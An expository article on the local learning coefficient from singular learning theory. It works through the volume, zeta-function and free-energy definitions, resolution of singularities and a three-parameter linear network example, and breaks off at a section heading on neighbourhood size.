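# The local learning coefficient: defining a model's effective complexity at a single parameter

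## What is a learning coefficient, and why would one want it for a single parameter?

The learning coefficient measures the complexity of a statistical model relative to the process that generates its data. It plays the role that the parameter count plays in classical statistics. For linear regression it equals half the number of parameters, and for a neural network it is usually less than half, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Sumio Watanabe introduced it around 2000, and it is the central quantity in singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics he built on algebraic geometry. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity calculated near one setting of the weights. It therefore describes one trained network, whereas the original coefficient describes an architecture, a data source and a prior taken together.

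### Loss, prior and posterior

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w. The parameter is a list of d real numbers (for a neural network, all its weights) and ranges over a bounded set W. An unknown true distribution q(x) generates n independent samples X1, …, Xn. The empirical loss of a parameter is its average negative log-likelihood on those samples,

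L_n(w) = −(1/n) [log p(X1|w) + … + log p(Xn|w)],

and the population loss L(w) is the expected value of the same quantity under q. In regression with Gaussian noise of variance one, both are half the mean squared error plus a constant.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence K(w) is the expected value of log q(x) − log p(x|w) under the true distribution q. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the model matches q exactly. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, writes the population loss as L(w) = S + K(w), where S is the entropy of q. Since S does not depend on w, L and K differ only by a constant and have their minima at the same parameters. The optimal set W0 contains every parameter with the lowest population loss. If K is zero on W0, q is "realisable" by the model.

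Bayesian statistics adds a prior φ(w), a probability density that fixes how much weight each parameter has before any data arrive. After n samples that weight becomes the posterior, which is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−n L_n(w)).

Because of the factor n, a given difference in loss counts for more as data accumulate. The integral of this expression over W is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. The free energy F_n is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Statisticians use it to choose between models because the model with the lower free energy assigns the observed data a higher probability.

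### Regular and singular models

Classical large-sample theory assumes that different parameters give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to a small step in each direction of parameter space, is positive definite everywhere. A model is called regular if it meets both conditions and singular otherwise. Linear regression is usually regular. Watanabe's examples of singular models include neural networks, normal mixtures, reduced rank regression and hidden Markov models, and he holds that models with layers or hidden variables are generally singular.

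Many neural networks can produce the same output with different weights. If a hidden unit uses the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet of the University of Melbourne calls such symmetries boring because they are present throughout the parameter space. He is interested in how degeneracy, the freedom to vary a parameter without changing the model, differs from one region to another.

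A linear network with three parameters already behaves this way. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output:

y = b(a1 x1 + a2 x2) + noise.

Let the inputs be independent with mean zero and variance one, let the noise be standard normal, and suppose that the true output is zero, so that y is noise alone. K is then half the expected square of the network's output, which gives

K = ½ b²(a1² + a2²).

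This is zero in two cases. If the output weight b is 0, a1 and a2 can take any values, so the optimal parameters include a plane. If a1 = a2 = 0, the hidden unit receives no input and b can take any value, which adds a line. W0 is the union of the plane and the line, which cross at the origin. Away from the origin, one can move in two directions from a point on the plane, and in one direction from a point on the line, without raising the loss. At the origin, one can change either b alone or a1 and a2 alone, but changing b together with a1 or a2 raises the loss, so W0 is not a smooth surface there.

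### The volume of near-optimal parameters

Suppose one tolerates a population loss up to ε above the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of parameters that qualify. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent in the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ as ε goes to zero.

In a model with two parameters and K = w1² + w2², the parameters with K ≤ ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. With d parameters and K equal to the sum of their squares, the disc becomes a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is a constant times ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that every regular model behaves this way near its optimum. The near-optimal sets are ellipsoids, and the steepness of the loss in each direction changes the constant but not the exponent.

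In singular models, the parameter count alone doesn't determine λ. With one parameter and K = w⁴, the points where K is within a tolerance ε of zero form the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4, half the value for a regular one-parameter model. A flatter minimum has a smaller coefficient because the volume of this near-optimal set shrinks more slowly as ε decreases.

The three-parameter network allows an exact calculation. Let (a1, a2) range over the unit disc and b over the interval from −1 to 1. The condition K ≤ ε then means that |b| times the length of (a1, a2) is at most √(2ε), and integration over the disc gives, for ε up to ½,

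V(ε) = 4π√(2ε) − 4πε.

The square root dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/2. If the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the volume of near-optimal parameters falls by a factor of about 10. In a regular model with three parameters, it would fall by a factor of 1,000. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives general rules for sums and products that lead to the same λ. The factor b² has coefficient 1/2, the factor a1² + a2² has coefficient 1, and the coefficient of a product of functions of separate variables is the smaller of the two.

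For a general model, one cannot integrate directly in this way. Watanabe's theory instead uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem gives a change of variables that locally turns K into a product of powers of single coordinates, and one can then read off the exponent. The exponent is always a positive rational number, and algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). In some models, a power of log(1/ε) also multiplies ε^λ, and the multiplicity m determines that power.

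Strictly, "volume" here means volume weighted by the prior. A smooth prior that is positive on W0 changes only the constant c. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice built from the Fisher information, can change λ too because it vanishes at the singularities. Watanabe notes that under this prior λ is at least d/2 in singular models.

### The price of complexity in the free energy

The volume exponent matters to statistics because it reappears in the free energy. Write the empirical loss as L_n(w) = L_n(w0) + K_n(w), where w0 is any optimal parameter and K_n is the part that varies with w. The free energy then splits into n L_n(w0), which measures fit, and minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w). Replace K_n for a moment by its expected value, and take that to be zero on W0. Parameters with K far above 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral, while those with K below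 1/n contribute nearly their full weight. The integral is therefore about as large as V(1/n), which is about c n^(−λ), and minus its logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. (If V(t) = c t^λ exactly, the integral of exp(−nt) against dV is cΓ(λ+1) n^(−λ), where Γ is the gamma function, so the rough argument gets the exponent right.)

The replacement of K_n by K needs a proof, because the data make K_n fluctuate. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, a paper for the 1999 NIPS conference, trapped the average free energy between two bounds. Jensen's inequality gives the upper one. For the lower one he showed that nK_n(w) is at least ½(nK(w) − A²), where A² is a random quantity whose expected value stays bounded as n grows. Halving K and subtracting a bounded term change only constants, so both bounds grow as λ log n. The later and more general form of the theorem reads

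F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n + lower-order terms.

It holds under technical conditions, one of which requires all the parameters in W0 to give the same distribution. These conditions hold when the truth is realisable. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023) say in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* that it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for experiments on real data.

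In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Gideon Schwarz published the BIC in 1978, and statisticians still use it to weigh fit against parameter count. The usual derivation approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic and evaluates a Gaussian integral. The result contains (2π/n)^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of K. The (d/2) log n term comes from the numerator. In the three-parameter network the determinant is zero at every optimal parameter, because the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue on the plane, two on the line, and none where they cross.

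Replacing d with the number of non-zero eigenvalues does not fix the BIC either. It works where the remaining directions are truly free, but *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, an introductory post on the theory, gives a similar loss for which the count at a crossing point is zero, as if the model had no working parameters. The volume exponent avoids this problem. For the three-parameter network, the BIC's complexity penalty would be 1.5 log n, but the correct penalty is 0.5 log n. With 10,000 samples, these penalties are 13.8 and 4.6.

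The same λ also determines how fast the Bayesian prediction error shrinks. Each new sample raises the expected free energy by the expected prediction error, so if that error has a regular expansion in n, it must shrink as λ/n. Watanabe's 1999 example is a network with two hidden units, a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx), again with a true output of zero. It has four parameters, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 2. Resolution of singularities gives λ = 2/3 for this network, so for large n its Bayesian error is a third of what the parameter count suggests.

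The learning coefficient λ can also be interpreted in terms of data compression. Encoding n data points with a regular model requires transmitting the model's d-dimensional parameter as well. A grid of spacing about 1/√n specifies the parameter precisely enough, and this adds (d/2) log n to the code length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* extends this result to singular models, where the added length is λ log n to leading order. When more parameters perform almost equally well, the chosen parameter can be specified less precisely.

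λ depends on the true function as well as the architecture. If the true output of the three-parameter network were x1 instead of zero, the optimal parameters would satisfy b·a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. In a large enough parameter space, these parameters form a smooth curve, and K rises quadratically in the two directions perpendicular to it, so λ would be 1 instead of 1/2.

### From a whole model to one trained network

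The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, which keeps the entire posterior and averages predictions over it. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) contrasts this with deep learning, where stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, follows a path through parameter space and returns only the point where the path ends. A learning coefficient for the whole of W can be a misleading measure of the network's complexity at that point.

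The three-parameter network shows one way this happens. Suppose training ends at a1 = a2 = 0 and b = 1, a point on the line. Near this point, b hardly varies, so K is nearly ½(a1² + a2²), and the volume of near-optimal parameters in a small surrounding region shrinks in proportion to ε. Near a point on the plane with b = 0 and a1 = 1, K is nearly ½b², and the volume shrinks only as √ε. Both points are perfect solutions that compute the zero function. The global coefficient is 1/2 because the volume near the plane shrinks more slowly and so dominates the total. Using that coefficient for the network on the line would understate the exponent there, which is 1, by half.

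Training may also stop somewhere that is not a global optimum. The global volume law then doesn't describe the endpoint, since a small enough ε excludes the endpoint and its surroundings. In the interview with Filan, Murfet gives the example of a loss in ten variables whose global minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, while minima at higher loss look like sums of nine or eight. The higher minima fit worse but are more degenerate, with coefficients of 9/2 and 4, compared with 5 for the global minimum. A Bayesian learner with limited data has to weigh the global minimum's better fit against its larger complexity penalty, and describing that tradeoff requires a coefficient for each minimum.

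A local coefficient is also useful in practice because it can differ between networks that share an architecture, data source and prior. The global λ is by definition the same for all of them, so it can't reflect how they were trained. Older complexity measures from learning theory, such as the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, have the same limit because they also describe a class of functions. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image collection with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Most runs reached zero training loss, but their estimated local coefficients differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The true coefficients of such networks are unknown, so only comparisons between the estimates are meaningful. The theorem relating λ to prediction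 error covers only Bayesian learning, and it is not known whether it extends to networks trained by gradient descent.

"Complexity" also has a restricted sense here. It is tempting to say that neural networks find simple functions because they favour parameters with low coefficients. J. Skalse objected that this is circular, since the model itself determines which functions have low coefficients, and Lau and colleagues accept the point. They construct a model with one parameter between 0 and 1,

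f(x, w) = w⁸ f1(x) + (1 − w⁸) f2(x),

where f1 is a simple function such as the identity and f2 is a random lookup table. If f1 is the truth, the loss is quadratic around w = 1 and λ = 1/2. If f2 is the truth, the loss grows as w¹⁶ around w = 0 and λ = 1/16. By this measure the lookup table is the less complex of the two. The coefficient measures how precisely one must set this particular model's parameters to obtain a function, and says nothing by itself about how short a description the function has. Lau and colleagues suspect that the two notions are closer in real neural networks, whose weights act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, but they offer this as a direction for research.

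### Origins

Historians usually date the global coefficient to Watanabe's *Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (2001), though his 1999 conference paper already contains the λ log n law. The volume picture is almost as old. In a grant report listed in KAKEN, Japan's research database, as *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, Watanabe wrote that prediction accuracy can be computed from the dimension of the volume of parameters with small Kullback information. His early results concerned the average free energy when the model can represent the true distribution. His 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, treated the free energy as a random variable, and a 2010 paper extended the theory to true distributions outside the model.

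Thresholds at a single point are part of this older mathematics. Watanabe's 2009 book defines them, and Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, studied them systematically, including at points on the boundary of the parameter space, where the inequalities that bound the space can change the answer. Lin wanted the global value, which is the smallest of the values at points, and point thresholds were his means of computing it. (His thresholds for ideals, the algebraic objects he worked with, are twice λ. In the convention of this subject a regular model has λ = d/2.)

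Exact values remain hard to derive. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for deep linear networks in 2024, but for networks with one hidden layer, Kurumadani (2026) proved only upper bounds, which match the known coefficient when the input is one-dimensional. In a 2023 preprint, Lau, Murfet and Wei put the point threshold to a new use, as a measurement of a single network. They named it the local learning coefficient and proposed estimating it by random sampling around the trained weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the AISTATS conference, has two more authors and reports tests on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

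## How is the coefficient defined at one parameter?

Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient by restricting the statistical problem to a neighbourhood of one parameter, w*. The neighbourhood is a closed ball B centred on w*, small enough that no parameter in B has a lower population loss than w*. The model and the true distribution are unchanged. They set the prior to zero outside B and, inside B, divide φ(w) by its total weight there, so that the new prior φ̄(w) integrates to one. They call the model, the truth and this new prior the local triplet. The triplet defines a separate statistical problem whose parameter space is B and whose optimal set is the parameters in B with loss equal to L(w*). The theory of the global coefficient applies to this problem as long as its technical conditions hold inside B.

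Only differences in loss matter, and L(w) − L(w*) equals K(w) − K(w*) because L and K differ by a constant. This difference is zero at w* and never negative in B. If w* fits the truth exactly, K(w*) is zero and the difference is K(w). Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, uses the letter K for the difference in every case, which keeps the formulas short. The theory also assumes that K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near each point, and that the prior is positive at w*.

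### Three definitions

The volume definition looks at the prior weight of the near-optimal parameters in the ball,

V(ε) = ∫ φ̄(w) dw over the w in B with K(w) ≤ ε.

As ε goes to zero, V(ε) behaves like c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1), where m is the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient λ(w*). It also equals the limit of log V(ε) / log ε, because the logarithmic factor grows too slowly to affect that limit.

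The zeta-function definition raises K to a complex power z and averages over the ball,

ζ(z) = ∫_B K(w)^z φ̄(w) dw.

The integral is finite when z has a positive real part. The function ζ has a unique extension, called its analytic continuation, to the rest of the complex plane except for isolated points called poles, where it becomes infinite. All the poles are negative real numbers, and the largest is −λ(w*).

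The free-energy definition uses the data. The local free energy is minus the logarithm of the likelihood integrated over the ball, and for large n

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ̄(w) dw = nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

Here λ(w*) is the coefficient of log n. Using φ in place of φ̄ changes only the bounded term.

All three definitions give λ = 1/2 for one parameter with K = w² and a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1. K is at most ε when |w| ≤ √ε, so V(ε) = √ε. The zeta function is the integral of w^(2z) from 0 to 1, which is 1/(2z + 1) and has its only pole at −1/2. (*The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) introduces analytic continuation with the same integral.) The integral of exp(−nw²) from 0 to 1 is about ½√(π/n), so its negative logarithm is about ½ log n plus a constant.

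They agree because all three describe the distribution of one random number. This number, T, is the value of K at a w drawn from the prior φ̄. Then V(ε) is the probability that T is at most ε, and ζ(z) is the expected value of T^z. Without sampling noise, the integral in the free energy is the expected value of exp(−nT) times a factor that does not depend on w. The coefficient measures how thinly the distribution of T is spread near zero. Watanabe calls the density of T, v(t) = V′(t), the state density.

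### From the volume to the free energy

Parameters whose K lies between t and t + dt have total prior weight v(t) dt, and each contributes the factor e^(−nt). Adding up these contributions gives

Z(n) = ∫_B exp(−nK(w)) φ̄(w) dw = ∫ e^(−nt) v(t) dt,

where t runs from zero upwards. The right-hand side is the Laplace transform of v. By the volume law, v(t) is close to cλ t^(λ−1) (log 1/t)^(m−1) for small t. Values of t far above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so one can use this approximation throughout. Substituting t = s/n gives

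Z(n) ≈ cλ n^(−λ) ∫ e^(−s) s^(λ−1) (log n − log s)^(m−1) ds.

For large n, log s is negligible beside log n, and the remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(λ). So Z(n) is about cλΓ(λ) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of Z(n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant, as in the free-energy formula. Conversely, because V never decreases, Karamata's Tauberian theorem, a standard result on Laplace transforms, gives the behaviour of V near zero from that of Z(n) at large n.

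The actual free energy contains the empirical version K_n in place of K. Watanabe writes the relation between them as

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) A_n(w),

where A_n is a noise term with mean zero. The parameters that matter have K of about t/n with t of order one. For them the two terms on the right are t and √t A_n, so the noise has the same size as the signal and does not grow with n. It can change the constant term of the free energy but not the coefficient of log n.

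This argument has a gap, since the formula for A_n divides by √K and becomes 0/0 on the optimal set. Watanabe fills this gap with the change of variables that also yields λ. In the new coordinates, the division by √K is possible, and A_n converges to a Gaussian process even where K is zero. The proof requires a condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio.

Lau and colleagues derive the local free-energy formula under the further assumption that no other minimiser in B has a smaller coefficient than w*. In the three-parameter network, a ball of radius 2 around the point a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1 would reach the plane b = 0, where the coefficient is ½. The free energy of that ball would grow as ½ log n, although the coefficient at its centre is 1. A ball small enough to exclude that plane avoids this problem.

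### From the zeta function to the volume

The zeta function is also an integral over the state density,

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt,

which makes it the Mellin transform of v. Suppose that v(t) = cλ t^(λ−1) for t between 0 and 1. The integral is then cλ/(z + λ). It converges only if the real part of z exceeds −λ, but the fraction is defined everywhere except at −λ, and this is the pole. If v also contains the factor (log 1/t)^(m−1), the denominator becomes (z + λ)^m.

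V(ε) generally contains many powers of ε, and each produces its own pole. The definition takes the largest pole because it comes from the smallest power, which dominates as ε goes to zero. The inverse Mellin transform recovers the volume from the poles by turning each one back into the corresponding power of t.

The three-parameter network shows the match exactly. Let (a1, a2) range over the unit disc and b over the interval from −1 to 1, and use plain volume as the weight. The set is a neighbourhood of the origin, though a cylinder and not a ball. Since K = ½b²(a1² + a2²) is a product, so is the zeta function:

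ζ(z) = 2^(−z) · 2/(2z + 1) · π/(z + 1).

The factor 2/(2z + 1) comes from b, and π/(z + 1) comes from a1 and a2. The poles, −1/2 and −1, are the negatives of the exponents of ε in the volume calculated earlier for this set, 4π√(2ε) − 4πε. The largest pole, −1/2, gives λ = 1/2 at the origin.

If b instead ranges from 1/2 to 3/2, the integral covers a neighbourhood of the point a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1. The integral of b^(2z) over this range is finite for every z, so the pole at −1/2 disappears. Only the pole at −1 remains, so λ = 1. Restricting the integral to a neighbourhood removes the poles that come from more degenerate points elsewhere.

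Lin worked out how both the exponents and the constants correspond. If the largest pole is simple (m = 1), the constant in front of n^(−λ) in Z(n) is Γ(λ) times the residue, the number that multiplies 1/(z + λ) near the pole. For K = w², the residue is 1/2 and Γ(1/2) is √π, which gives the ½√(π/n) found by direct integration.

Algebraic geometers often state the definition without complex numbers, and *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) uses this form. Here λ(w*) is the least upper bound of the numbers c for which K^(−c) has a finite integral near w*. This matches the zeta-function definition because, as z = −c moves left along the real line, the integral stops converging at the first pole. For K = w², the integral of |w|^(−2c) near zero is finite exactly when c is below 1/2, so λ(0) = 1/2.

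### Resolution of singularities

Direct integration works for the network because K is a product of simple factors. In general, the optimal set can have crossings and cusps, and we cannot read V(ε) off the shape of K. The zeta function is easier to handle because it splits into one-variable integrals whenever K is a monomial (a product of powers of single coordinates). Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some change of variables puts K in that form.

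Near w*, the theorem provides a d-dimensional manifold M and an analytic map w = g(u) from M to the parameter space. Coordinate patches, called charts, cover M, and in each chart

K(g(u)) = u1^(2k1) ⋯ ud^(2kd),

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u1^(h1) ⋯ ud^(hd)|.

Here |g′(u)| is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g stretches or shrinks volume. The exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers, and b(u) is a positive function, unrelated to the network's output weight. The powers of u in K are even because K is never negative. Where K is zero, at least one coordinate with k_j > 0 is zero, so in each chart the optimal set consists of coordinate planes that cross at right angles. Mathematicians call this a normal crossing.

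The map g is one-to-one away from the zeros of K, but it may collapse many points onto one where K is zero. It is also proper, meaning that the set of points it sends into any closed, bounded set is itself closed and bounded, so finitely many charts are enough.

In the coordinates u, each chart contributes to the zeta function an integral of the form

∫ u1^(2k1 z + h1) ⋯ ud^(2kd z + hd) b(u) du.

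If b is constant and each u_j runs from 0 to 1, this is a constant times the product of the factors 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1). Each factor with k_j > 0 has a pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and a coordinate with k_j = 0 has none. If b varies, one can expand it in a Taylor series around the centre of the chart. The additional terms have higher powers of u, which amount to larger values of h_j, so their poles lie further left. Adding up the charts cannot cancel the largest pole, since every chart makes a positive contribution. The result is

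λ(w*) = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all coordinates j and over the charts centred at points that g sends to w*. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in a single chart that attain this minimum.

A given K has infinitely many resolutions, with different charts and exponents. All the resolutions give the same minimum, because the volume law depends only on K and the prior.

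*Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) derives the free energy from the monomial form without a Mellin transform. It treats u as a random draw from the prior and splits the distribution of u into the distribution of the monomial's value and the distribution of u given that value. The distribution of the value determines the order of magnitude, and conditioning on the value handles the singular part and the noise. This avoids the step in Watanabe's derivation that discards lower-order terms when inverting the Mellin transform.

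### Two worked examples

The function K = w1²w2⁴ is already a monomial, so no change of variables is necessary and both h_j are zero. The exponents are k1 = 1 and k2 = 2, which give the candidates 1/2 and 1/4, and λ = 1/4 at the origin. Integrating over the square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates confirms this:

V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2).

Lau and colleagues obtain this K, up to a constant factor, from the regression model y = w1w2²x + noise when the true output is zero. All second derivatives of K are zero at the origin, so the Hessian does not distinguish the quadratic direction from the quartic one. The coefficient depends on the quartic direction, where the loss rises more slowly.

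The sum a1² + a2² is not a monomial, but one blow-up is enough to make it one. A blow-up replaces a point by the set of directions leading out of it. Set a1 = u and a2 = uv, where v is the slope of the line from the origin to (a1, a2). Then

K = u²(1 + v²), with Jacobian |u|.

For slopes between −1 and 1, the factor 1 + v² lies between 1 and 2, and a factor that stays between two positive constants does not change the exponent. The exponent therefore depends only on u, with k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The steeper lines need a second chart, a1 = uv and a2 = u, which gives the same value by symmetry. This matches the expected value of d/2 for a regular model with d = 2 parameters.

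The exponent h accounts for how g shrinks area near u = 0. The map g sends every point with u = 0 to the origin, whatever its slope v, so a region of the (u, v) plane near u = 0 covers very little area in the original coordinates. Without the Jacobian, the formula would give 1/2. The same effect appears in polar coordinates, where K is r² and the area element is r dr dθ.

For the three-parameter network, the same blow-up of a1 and a2 turns K into ½b²u²(1 + v²). At the origin, b contributes 1/2 and u contributes 1, the same two numbers as the poles found by integration. The method also works for higher powers. It turns (a1² + a2²)⁴ into u⁸ times a positive factor, which gives λ = 2/8 = 1/4, even though the optimal set is a single point and no direction is completely flat.

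Most models need many blow-ups, and finding them is hard. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) describe the task as generally impractical and avoid it for models with two parameters whose K behaves like a polynomial. Their algorithm uses the Newton polygon, which is built from the polynomial's exponents. Each term w1^i w2^j gives a point (i, j) and the quadrant above and to the right of it. The polygon is the smallest convex region that contains all of these quadrants. If the diagonal i = j enters the region at (δ, δ), then λ = 1/δ in suitable coordinates. For w1²w2⁴ the diagonal enters at (4, 4), and for a1² + a2² it enters at (1, 1), so the values are again 1/4 and 1.

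In unsuitable coordinates, δ can suggest the wrong λ. For example, the terms of (w1 − w2)² give δ = 1 and suggest λ = 1. With s = w1 − w2 as a coordinate, the function becomes s², which gives δ = 2 and the correct value, λ = 1/2. Varchenko's earlier procedure looks for suitable coordinates step by step but may never finish. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identified the cases in which it fails and treated them separately, so their algorithm always stops with the exact value. They applied it to small networks that have polynomial activations and repeat the same weights in every layer, and found that adding layers can lower the coefficient.

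### Changing the parameterization

A measure of a network's complexity should not depend on the units in which one records its weights. The local learning coefficient satisfies this requirement for every smooth change of parameters that has a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove it from the volume definition. Let ψ be such a change, and let the new loss at ψ(w) equal the old loss at w. The near-optimal set in the new parameters is the image of the old one, so its volume is

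Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det Dψ(w)| dw over the w near w* with K(w) ≤ ε,

where det Dψ is the Jacobian determinant of ψ. On a small closed ball the determinant is continuous and never zero, so its absolute value lies between two positive constants c1 and c2. It follows that

c1 V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ c2 V(ε).

Take logarithms and divide by log ε. The constants contribute log c1 / log ε and log c2 / log ε, which go to zero with ε, so both volumes have the same exponent. They also have the same multiplicity, since constant factors cannot add or remove a power of the logarithm. (The image of a ball is usually not a ball, but any small enough neighbourhood gives the same exponent.)

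At a fixed ε, constant factors still affect the volume. If K = w² and we record the parameter as s = w/10, then K = 100s². For ε = 0.01, the near-optimal interval has length 0.2 in w and 0.02 in s, and the second derivative rises from 2 to 200. With d parameters, the same change of units divides the volume by 10^d. The exponent is 1/2 per parameter in both descriptions.

The rescaling symmetry of a ReLU unit preserves a neural network's outputs but alters the Hessian. Lau and colleagues note that this undermined earlier complexity measures based on the Hessian, which could assign different values to two networks that compute the same function. The local learning coefficient is the same for both.

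The inverse must be smooth too. The map w = s³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse has infinite slope at zero. The map turns K = w² into s⁶, and plain volume in s would give λ = 1/6 instead of 1/2. Including the Jacobian 3s² in the prior restores the correct value, since (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2. A blow-up also lacks a smooth inverse, and the exponents h_j make the same correction there. Lin proves that, in general, a change of variables that is invertible only away from the optimal set preserves the threshold, provided that one multiplies the prior by the Jacobian.

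### Factors of two in the literature

Published values of the threshold can differ by a factor of 2 for the same model. One cause is that papers define k differently. Watanabe writes K as u^(2k) and divides h + 1 by 2k, while Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues write the function as u^k and divide h + 1 by k. Both conventions give the same λ, but mixing them doubles or halves it. For w1²w2⁴, using Watanabe's k = 2 in the formula (h + 1)/k would give 1/2 instead of 1/4.

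Definitions of an ideal's threshold also differ by a factor of two. In many models K lies between two constant multiples of a sum of squares f1² + … + fr². For the three-parameter network, the functions are b·a1 and b·a2. The ideal they generate consists of all their combinations with analytic coefficients. Different sets of generators for the same ideal give the same threshold, so one can replace complicated generators with simpler ones. Aoyagi defines the threshold of an ideal as that of the sum of squares, so it equals λ. Lin takes the square root of the sum first, so the threshold is 2λ.

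| Source | Quantity | Value for K = w1²w2⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Watanabe | K = u^(2k), minimum of (h + 1)/(2k) | 1/4 |
| Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues | K = u^k, minimum of (h + 1)/k | 1/4 |
| Aoyagi | threshold of the ideal generated by w1w2² | 1/4 |
| Lin | threshold of the ideal generated by w1w2² | 1/2 |

Lin also writes the zeta function with K^(−z) instead of K^z. This changes the sign of the poles, so his λ is the smallest pole instead of the negative of the largest.

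Values from algebraic geometry need further care because most of that literature works over the complex numbers. The complex threshold of a function is never greater than 1, but the real threshold can be. For example, a regular model with four parameters has λ = 2.

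## How small must the neighbourhood be, and does the answer depend on it?

Every small enough ball around w* gives the same exponent, so the local learning coefficient does not depend on the exact radius. How small the ball must be varies from one parameter to another. A ball that is too large can give a different number even if no parameter in it has a lower loss than w*.

### One parameter, three exponents

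The three-parameter network has K = ½b²(a1² + a2²). We consider the point a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1, which is at distance 1 from the plane b = 0, whose parameters are also optimal. We draw a ball of radius r around the point and use plain volume as the weight.

If r is below 1, the optimal parameters in the ball form a segment of the line a1 = a2 = 0, with b running from 1 − r to 1 + r. For a given b, the condition K ≤ ε confines (a1, a2) to a disc of area 2πε/b². Adding up the discs along the segment gives, for small ε,

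V(ε) ≈ 4πrε / (1 − r²).

The exponent is 1 for every such r, but the constant in front of ε grows from about 8 at r = 0.5 to about 625 at r = 0.99 because the discs widen as b approaches zero.

If r is above 1, the ball also contains a piece of the plane, a disc of radius √(r² − 1) around the origin. Above and below a point of this disc at distance ρ from the origin, b can move by √(2ε)/ρ before K exceeds ε. Integrating over the disc gives

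V(ε) ≈ 4π√(r² − 1) √(2ε),

and the exponent is 1/2.

At r = 1 the ball touches the plane only at the origin. Close to the origin it contains only parameters with b above roughly ½(a1² + a2²), which excludes most of the near-optimal parameters there. The volume is then about 3πε^(2/3). The exponent 2/3 depends on the curvature of the ball's surface and differs from the exponents for both the line and the plane. A cube with one face touching the plane would give an exponent of 1/2.

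### What a larger ball can do

A larger ball contains all the near-optimal parameters of a smaller one and perhaps some more, so V(ε) cannot shrink as the radius grows, as long as no lower loss enters the ball. For ε below 1, log ε is negative, so a larger V(ε) makes the ratio log V(ε) / log ε smaller. The exponent is the limit of this ratio, so it either falls or stays the same as the ball grows. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025), a study of stochastic gradient descent, derives the same fact from the global theory, in which the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the coefficients at its points.

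The argument fails once the ball contains a parameter with a lower loss than w*. For example, the one-parameter loss L(w) = w² − w³ has a local minimum at w* = 0 and is negative for w above 1. In a ball of radius 0.5, the parameters with L(w) ≤ ε form an interval of length about 2√ε, so the exponent is 1/2. In a ball of radius 1.5, every w between 1 and 1.5 also satisfies L(w) ≤ ε, however small ε is. The volume therefore approaches 0.5 instead of zero, and the exponent is 0. The same happens in any model with a continuous loss, because a loss that is lower than L(w*) at one parameter is also lower throughout a small region around it.

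Measuring the loss from its lowest value in the ball, instead of from L(w*), avoids the zero. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) defines the threshold of a compact set this way. In the ball of radius 1.5, the loss is lowest at the endpoint w = 1.5, where its slope is non-zero, so the exponent is 1. The exponent has risen from 1/2, but it now describes the loss near the endpoint rather than near w*.

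### Why all small balls agree

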